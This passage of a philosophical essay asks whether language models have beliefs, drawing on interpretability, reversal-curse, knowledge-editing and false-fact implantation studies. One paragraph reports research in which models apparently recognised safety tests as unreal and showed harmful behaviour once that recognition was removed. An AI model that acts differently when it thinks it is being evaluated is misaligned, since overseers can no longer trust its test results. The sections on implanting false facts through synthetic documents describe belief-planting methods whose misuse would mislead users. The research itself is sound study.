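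The false answer was strongest in the last row of the table, where the prompt told the model to treat the user as authoritative. This result is harder to interpret than the others because a person could obey that instruction without changing her mind about France. Belief dominance seems to rise with both acceptance and obedience, so we can't use it to distinguish a new judgment from a supposition. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as a representation of a concept that emerges in response to an input and guides what the model does, and suppositions also meet that definition.

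The results do count against one version of the override reading, in which the model keeps representing Paris as before and switches to the user's answer only at the end. If that were right, Paris should dominate the reasoning even when the final answer is New York. But New York usually dominated in those cases, and when one answer became stronger, the other often became weaker. The weights may still store Paris as they always did, with the context reducing how much of that information becomes active.

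However, the models reasoned in writing and probably named both cities, so an activation might encode New York because the model had just written about it. Averaging over all the reasoning reduces the influence of a passing mention, but Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues leave a full comparison between the activations and the written text to future work.

They also intervened while the model reasoned, repeatedly adding a vector that encoded the answer it had not chosen. On factual questions, this moved the balance between the two answers in the intended direction in 67 to 85 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. This is evidence that the representations affect the decision. But any shift in the answers' scores in that direction counted as a success, however small, so these figures don't measure how often a model changed its answer.

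To test whether the models had access to this competition, the researchers showed each one 30 prompts labelled low, middle or high according to how dominant an answer had been, then asked it to label new prompts. They didn't explain what the labels meant. On factual questions the models were right 42 to 54 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. When the researchers inserted a vector for the false answer into Gemma's activations without changing the text, Gemma labelled that answer's dominance high on 47 per cent of prompts, up from 17 per cent. Gemma could evidently detect something about the state of the competition, though not very reliably. On a second task, working out what a pronoun refers to, Llama did barely better than chance.

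The wording of the user's claim and the choice of model also matter. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) paired facts with many expressions of belief and gave them to 16 models with 1 to 30 billion weights. Larger models followed the context less than smaller ones, and models trained to follow instructions followed it less than their base models. Some wordings persuaded the models more consistently than others. Good judgment requires some sensitivity to wording, since we should want a model to treat "I'm certain that" differently from "I vaguely recall that". But it is harder to describe a model as weighing the claim if its answer changes between two equally confident wordings.

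We could ask the model whether it accepts that Melbourne is the capital or is just playing along. Its answer would be some evidence, but models can be wrong about how they reach their answers. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier work by Lindsey and colleagues, in which a model's account of how it did an addition had little to do with how it actually got the result.

A better test would look for the mark that the supposition reading predicts, and Gurnee and colleagues have found a candidate using the Jacobian lens. During safety tests of Claude models, they sometimes found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the J-space, although the model hadn't written them. Removing these representations could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not shown before. Apparently, it had behaved differently because it took the situation to be unreal. Researchers could try the same with the capital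 of Australia. They would tell a model to suppose that the capital is Melbourne, then ask it to book the flight to see the minister, both before and after removing any such words from its activations. If it chose Canberra before the removal and Melbourne afterwards, the mark had been stopping the model from treating the supposition as a fact.

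## How stored beliefs are written and revised

People often acquire standing beliefs by making judgments. Someone who reads the announcement about Melbourne at breakfast and accepts it will usually still believe it at dinner, without having tried to remember it. A model that reads and accepts the same announcement keeps nothing of that judgment after the conversation ends, because the conversation doesn't change its weights. It acquires its stored information in training, and developers choose when to train it and on what text.

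### Consolidation and amnesia

Psychologists call the process that turns a fresh memory into a lasting one "consolidation". James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly gave an influential account of it in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (1995). The hippocampus, a structure deep inside the brain, can record a new experience after a single exposure, while the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns slowly. They proposed that the hippocampus reactivates recent memories many times, and that each reactivation slightly changes the connections in the neocortex, until the neocortex can support the memory alone.

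An experiment with a small neural network illustrates why a brain might need both a fast and a slow learning system. The network first learned facts about plants and animals, then about penguins, which are birds but swim and can't fly. When it trained on penguins alone, it learned quickly but lost some of what it had learned about other animals. When it trained on penguins mixed with the older examples, it learned more slowly and kept the rest. A fast store makes new information available at once, while slow, mixed practice adds it to the shared connections without this loss.

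A language model has something like both systems. Training on a mixture of text changes the weights in small steps, while the context takes in a new fact immediately. But nothing automatically transfers information from the context to the weights, so the news about Melbourne never reaches the weights unless a developer trains the model on the conversation.

A language model with frozen weights is similar to a person with anterograde amnesia. In 1953, a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus on both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could follow a conversation and still knew a great deal from before the operation, but he soon forgot new people and events. The model can likewise use knowledge from training and reason about the text in its context, but it forms no lasting memory of the conversation.

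The comparison is less accurate in the details. Molaison tended to lose new information as soon as he turned to something else, whereas a model can keep the announcement in its context through an hour of work on a spreadsheet. But over several days Molaison got better at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, although he didn't remember practising. A model with frozen weights doesn't get better at anything from one conversation to the next. A user can, however, restore what the model had in its context by pasting an old conversation into a new one, which nobody could do for Molaison.

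### Helton's argument

Nobody concludes that Molaison had no beliefs. Still, one might think that a system's stored information counts as belief only if the system has some ability to revise it. Helton argues for a requirement of this kind in *The Revisability View of Belief*.

She starts from the norm that people ought to revise a belief when they have strong enough evidence against it, even if some other obligation outweighs this one. If you believe there is fruit on the kitchen table and then see an empty bowl, you ought to change your mind. But nobody can have a rational obligation to do what they are mentally incapable of doing. We don't expect a two-month-old baby to notice that a drawing of the human body is inaccurate. So a belief must be something its holder can revise in response to strong counter-evidence. A state that no evidence could change may be an assumption or a pretence,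 but it isn't a belief, even if it guides what the person does.

"Can" is fairly weak here, since the change needn't be voluntary or even likely. A parent who refuses to accept that her child stole cigarettes may still believe the child is innocent, provided she would give up that belief if the evidence became overwhelming. Helton compares such cases to a glass wrapped in padding, which is still breakable even though it doesn't break when struck. The test is whether the state changes in some possible situation where the subject's psychological mechanisms stay the same. Helton says explicitly that this applies to machines too.

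The revision also has to be rational, which means that it must respond to the evidence, go in the direction the evidence supports, and come about in a suitable way. In one of Helton's examples, a person who believes that extraterrestrials don't exist reads in a reliable newspaper that the government has captured one. She is so shocked that she falls off her chair, and the blow to her head happens to wipe out her old belief. The evidence caused a change in the right direction, but she didn't revise her belief rationally.

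Goldstein and Levinstein consider the objection that if a model stops learning when its training ends, it can't revise anything in response to a user's evidence, so on Helton's view it has no beliefs. They reply that models learn from their context. For example, a model will often answer a question about Marie Curie's nationality better if the user first gives Einstein's and Gandhi's. They also cite a 2021 study in which GPT-2 learned from examples in its prompt much as an ideal Bayesian reasoner would. The model doesn't keep what it learned for later conversations, but people forget some of their beliefs too.

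The coin experiments in *Same Answer, Different Future* are more relevant than the nationality examples, because several models changed an estimate when new tosses counted against it. The nationality examples may only show the model what sort of answer the user wants, and they contain no evidence against anything the model believed about Curie.

Goldstein and Levinstein allow that a model might have occurrent beliefs without standing ones, because its activations change in response to evidence. The representations in its weights never do, so rational obligations don't apply to them.

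### Where the ability to revise would have to be

The belief that changes in a conversation may not be an occurrent one, though. During the hour on the spreadsheet, the news about Melbourne is more like a short-lived standing belief, and the model gives it up if the user then admits that the announcement was a joke. The activations of a single forward pass can't be the belief that is revised, because the pass ends before the user can supply more evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein's reply therefore defends these short-lived beliefs better than it defends occurrent ones.

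The reply doesn't change the information in the weights. Like the padding around the glass, the announcement stopped a disposition from showing but didn't remove it.

Training changes the weights, so the information there might be revisable, depending on whether training is one of the model's own psychological mechanisms. Thomas Hofweber and colleagues, in *Are language models rational?*, think it isn't. They describe fine-tuning (further training on selected material) and editing as external modifications to a model rather than its own responses to reasons.

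Someone else's control over training isn't enough to show that a model revises its beliefs irrationally, since pupils can learn rationally from books their teachers choose. But a pupil can ask whether a book is reliable before accepting what it says, and *Believe It or Not* (2025) suggests that training lacks this step. Before training a Llama model on documents that a language model had written to support false claims, the researchers asked it to rate them. It rated many of them highly synthetic, but training on them still changed its beliefs.

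People sometimes absorb claims from advertisements that they wouldn't trust if they thought about it, and Helton allows that beliefs can begin this way. Her requirement concerns what happens to them afterwards. Training might satisfy it in a crude way, since a claim that appears in thousands of documents will generally affect the weights more than one that appears once. But sensitivity to the amount of testimony is a poor substitute for sensitivity to its quality when one person can generate thousands of documents in an afternoon.

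Molaison's case makes it harder to deny, on Helton's grounds, that frozen weights hold beliefs. If someone had told him that a shop he had known since childhood had closed, he could have accepted this and, half an hour later, suggested going there. While his brain remained injured, he presumably couldn't have permanently revised his belief that the shop was there, yet it would be very strange to say that he didn't have that belief. Helton could reply that a brief revision is enough for belief, but then it should be enough for a model too. Or she could say that he still had the ability to revise the belief and his injury only kept him from using it. That seems to describe frozen weights better than a missing hippocampus, since a developer can train the same weights again.

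So the argument gives some reason to doubt that the weights hold beliefs, but not a conclusive one. A stronger reason would be that training stores facts in a form that models can't use the way people use their beliefs.

### Reading a fact and training on it

There is evidence of this for one very simple inference. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For 30 of these people the name always came before the description, and for another 30 the description always came first. A third group of 30 appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such facts are reversible. Each fact had 30 paraphrases in each order used, which made 3,600 training sentences. The researchers then asked the model about the first two groups in new words.

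| Order in the sentence | Trained on it, asked in the same order | Trained on it, asked in reverse | Given it in the prompt, asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% | 100% |

These results are for the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights. The 50 per cent figure is low partly because the model had to reproduce a whole description exactly. In the prompt test, the model also saw three worked examples. Even the smallest GPT-3, with 350 million weights, answered at least 96 per cent of the questions in that test correctly.

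A model might have learned the reversed fact too weakly to produce it. To check, Berglund and colleagues compared the probabilities that models assigned to the right name and to a random name from the training set. They found no significant difference in 12 training runs across four model sizes. An ordinary belief that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time" would include knowing who directed it, but the models had no detectable tendency to favor her name.

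The training objective suggests why. For a sentence "$A$ is $B$", a model that predicts one token after another learns by reducing

$$-\log P(A)-\log P(\text{is}\mid A)-\log P(B\mid A\text{ is})$$

The last term rewards the model for predicting $B$ from $A$, but no term rewards the reverse. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the update may add information about $B$ to the model's representation of $A$, as in the enrichment step of factual recall, but that nothing in the training objective favors adding information about $A$ to its representation of $B$.

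Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern with facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time but, given the parent, could name the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. They call this evidence tentative because they didn't know what was in GPT-4's training text. People also find some things harder to recall backwards, such as the alphabet, but Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark as the one in their main experiment.

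Developers can reduce the reversal curse by changing how they train models. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, note that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens, since many facts are rare and may appear in only one order. They trained models on both ordinary text and the same text reversed, keeping pieces such as names intact. These models did far better on reversed questions. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill gaps in text, got about 80 per cent on one reversal test where Llama got 0. A different method of fine-tuning raised Llama's score by about 70 points. The failure therefore comes largely from how training writes facts into the weights, which can store a fact so that the model can recall it in either direction.

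Berglund and colleagues' prompt test was easier than their training test in one way, because the prompt contained only the fact the model needed. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made the comparison fairer. They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on 3,600 sentences or put all the same sentences in its context. The model then had to choose the right celebrity from four names. With the sentences in context, it got nearly all the reversed questions right. After fine-tuning, it got almost none right, worse than guessing, because it always chose names it had learned to produce after a description.

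The gap between fine-tuning and context was smaller on other tasks. In one, the model learned a hundred made-up comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and had to reverse them. In another, it learned 69 pairs of statements, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon", and had to infer that all troff are yomp. The model did better on both tasks when the statements were in its context, but fine-tuning gave some above-chance results on the inferences. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that word associations are enough to get a few of the inferences right.

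They also built a larger body of invented knowledge, with 110 categories of animals and objects described in 2,200 short articles. It copied the structure of real categories but replaced the words, so that dogs became "gruds" and mammals "abmes". On this material, the fine-tuned model did better than chance even on reversals. Related facts may have helped it infer the answer, much as knowing that eagles have wings makes it easier to guess that they are birds. The model still did better overall with the articles in its context, but this hardly helped with categories about which the articles stated only one fact.

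Most human beliefs are connected to related knowledge, so experiments on isolated facts about celebrities may make training look worse than it is. The main experiments also used only one model, and a smaller version of Gemini did worse from context than from fine-tuning on some of the inferences.

The most interesting result for the comparison with consolidation came when Lampinen and colleagues changed the training text. They had a model read the material in its context and write out what followed from it, including rephrasings and reversals, then fine-tuned on both these inferences and the original text. With this change, fine-tuning worked almost as well on the celebrities as putting the text in context, which had given near-perfect scores, and it worked better than context in many of the tests on invented categories. The inferences all followed from the original text, so they added no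 new facts about the world, but they put the information in a form that training could store usefully.

This resembles consolidation in that a fast system takes in the material first and then helps train a slow one. McClelland co-wrote the study. *Latent learning* (2025), a follow-up he wrote with Lampinen and others, argues that memory for particular episodes complements learning in the weights because it lets a system reuse its experiences flexibly. In the experiments, though, the researchers decided what the model should reason about and when to train it on the results. People do at least some of this on their own.

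### Implanting facts

Developers sometimes want to change a single fact in a model without retraining it on everything else. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) treats this as belief updating and describes a separate network trained to make the changes. These updates could correct false answers and make related answers more consistent. The paper also reports that the models had the qualities of belief only to a limited extent.

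*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) examines what else should change after an edit. If an engineer edits a model so that Australia's capital is Melbourne, the model should also say that a new ambassador to Australia would work in Melbourne. The study tested leading editing methods on thousands of edits and found that they often failed to change such related facts, even though the tests covered only consequences at most two steps from a single edited fact. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, gave the best results. The title of *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) suggests that researchers still consider the problem open.

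Some editing failures may be the engineer's fault. A person who heard that the capital had moved would want to know when and why, and whether Parliament had moved too. An edit supplies none of this, and there may be no right way to change the rest of the model's information.

To implant a false fact, a developer can have a language model write thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other texts that take the fact for granted, then train the target model on these synthetic documents as on ordinary text. *Believe It or Not* tested how deeply models believed facts implanted this way. The tests checked whether a fact affected answers to questions several steps removed, whether it survived challenges and the model's own scrutiny, and whether probes found it represented like a fact from ordinary training. Prompting and direct edits to the weights did not implant facts deeply. Training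 on synthetic documents often did, but facts that contradicted basic knowledge about the world remained fragile, and probes could distinguish them from real knowledge.

Models trained on these documents also rated the documents in their own subject area as more realistic than the original model did. We would expect this of a belief, because people find a report more credible when it agrees with what they already think. It is also a little worrying, because the training that implanted the false claim made the models worse at recognising its source.

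*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to get a similar depth of belief without training a new model for each fact. The researchers trained a model on synthetic documents, each preceded by a statement of the relevant fact in the prompt, to teach it to treat facts listed there as true. This worked better than prompting the original model. But when a user argued back over several turns, the model gave up these facts more readily than 25 comparison models gave up facts trained into their weights. The comparison was rather uneven, because each of the 25 models had trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

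It therefore seems that a model can often reason more easily from a fact in its context, while a fact that enough training has put into its weights is harder to dislodge in conversation. In people, a single standing belief is usually both easy to reason from and hard to dislodge.

But holding out against a user is not always a sign of belief. A model with a well-founded belief should keep it if the user only repeats "You're wrong", but change its mind if the user produces an official record that settles the matter. Helton uses the term *idées fixes* for states that began with good evidence but can no longer respond to any. An implanted fact that survived every challenge would be more like an *idée fixe* than a belief. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to vary the quality of the evidence while keeping the pressure the same.

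### Which norms apply

Helton's argument assumes that beliefs are subject to rational norms. In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber and colleagues ask when a model's stored information is too. They start from the claim that a false belief is defective just because it is false. If you aren't the head chef at a French restaurant, it is a mistake to believe that you are, but not to imagine it. In a model trained only to predict text, the purpose of internal states is to help with prediction. A false representation that improves prediction serves that purpose well, so they argue that it isn't a belief, even if it represents the world.

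If developers later train a model by rewarding truthful answers, truth may become the standard of correctness for its internal states themselves, and then they can be beliefs. Those beliefs should also be consistent with each other, because contradictory beliefs can't all be true. On this view, two models might both store the information that Canberra is the capital of Australia while only one of them believes it. The difference would be the purpose of their training, which no test of their current behaviour could directly show.

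To apply the norm to degrees of belief, Hofweber and colleagues need a way to measure them. They ask the model "Is it the case that $p$?" and define its credence, or strength of belief, as

$$cr(p)=\frac{as(p)}{as(p)+ds(p)}$$

where $as(p)$ is the total probability of answers that agree and $ds(p)$ that of answers that disagree. Evasive answers drop out. If a model agrees that Canberra is the capital with probability 0.6 and disagrees with probability 0.15, its credence is $0.6/0.75=0.8$. The measure relies on what the model would say, so it fails for a model that can lie.

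Suppose that the same model has a credence of 0.4 that Canberra is *not* the capital. The two credences add up to 1.2, and the philosopher James Joyce has an argument against credences that don't add up to 1. We can measure inaccuracy by adding the squared distances of the credences from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. If Canberra is the capital, the model's inaccuracy is $0.2^2+0.4^2=0.20$. If it isn't, the inaccuracy is $0.8^2+0.6^2=1.00$. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 would give 0.18 and 0.98, so they are more accurate whether or not Canberra is the capital, which is a reason to prefer them if the aim is truth.

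This norm applies however the model got into its present state. An engineer who edits a model's stored capital of Australia from Canberra to Melbourne hasn't given the model a reason to change its belief, and the edit is neither rational nor irrational on the model's part. But if the model then says that Melbourne is the capital and that the government sits in the capital, yet denies that the government sits in Melbourne, its beliefs are inconsistent. When an edit has this result, the model fails to meet a standard that applies to it, provided that its training aimed at truth.

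It is harder to say whether an incoherent model is irrational, because its original training taught it to imitate text that contradicts itself, and it may be doing that successfully. To separate irrationality from successful imitation, Hofweber and colleagues in a companion study trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text with a controlled amount of incoherence. They report that the model's probabilities appeared to track the incoherence in the text, which they take largely as a sign that rational norms are effective. Existing methods of updating, however, fell far short of an ideal Bayesian.

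Hofweber and colleagues do not think that norms of revision apply to present models, because it is unclear what would count as a model's evidence. This conflicts with Helton's premise that whoever holds a belief ought to revise it on strong counter-evidence. If she is right, a state to which no such norm applies is not a belief, whatever the model's training rewarded.

Helton allows that a state can be a belief if no evidence ever contradicts it, because it then never fails to respond to contrary evidence. If models have no evidence, everything they store would pass her test automatically, but this wouldn't show whether they can revise what they store.

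Models do seem to have evidence. Hofweber and colleagues themselves count what people learn from others in communication as evidence, and a user who pastes in a government page naming Canberra as the capital is communicating something relevant. If this is evidence, a model that has accepted the news about Melbourne ought to reconsider it, and can do so within the conversation. But the conversation can't change what the weights store. Whether that stored information is open to rational revision depends on whether training can count as the model's own response to evidence. The Llama model that learned from documents it rated as synthetic is a reason to doubt that it can.
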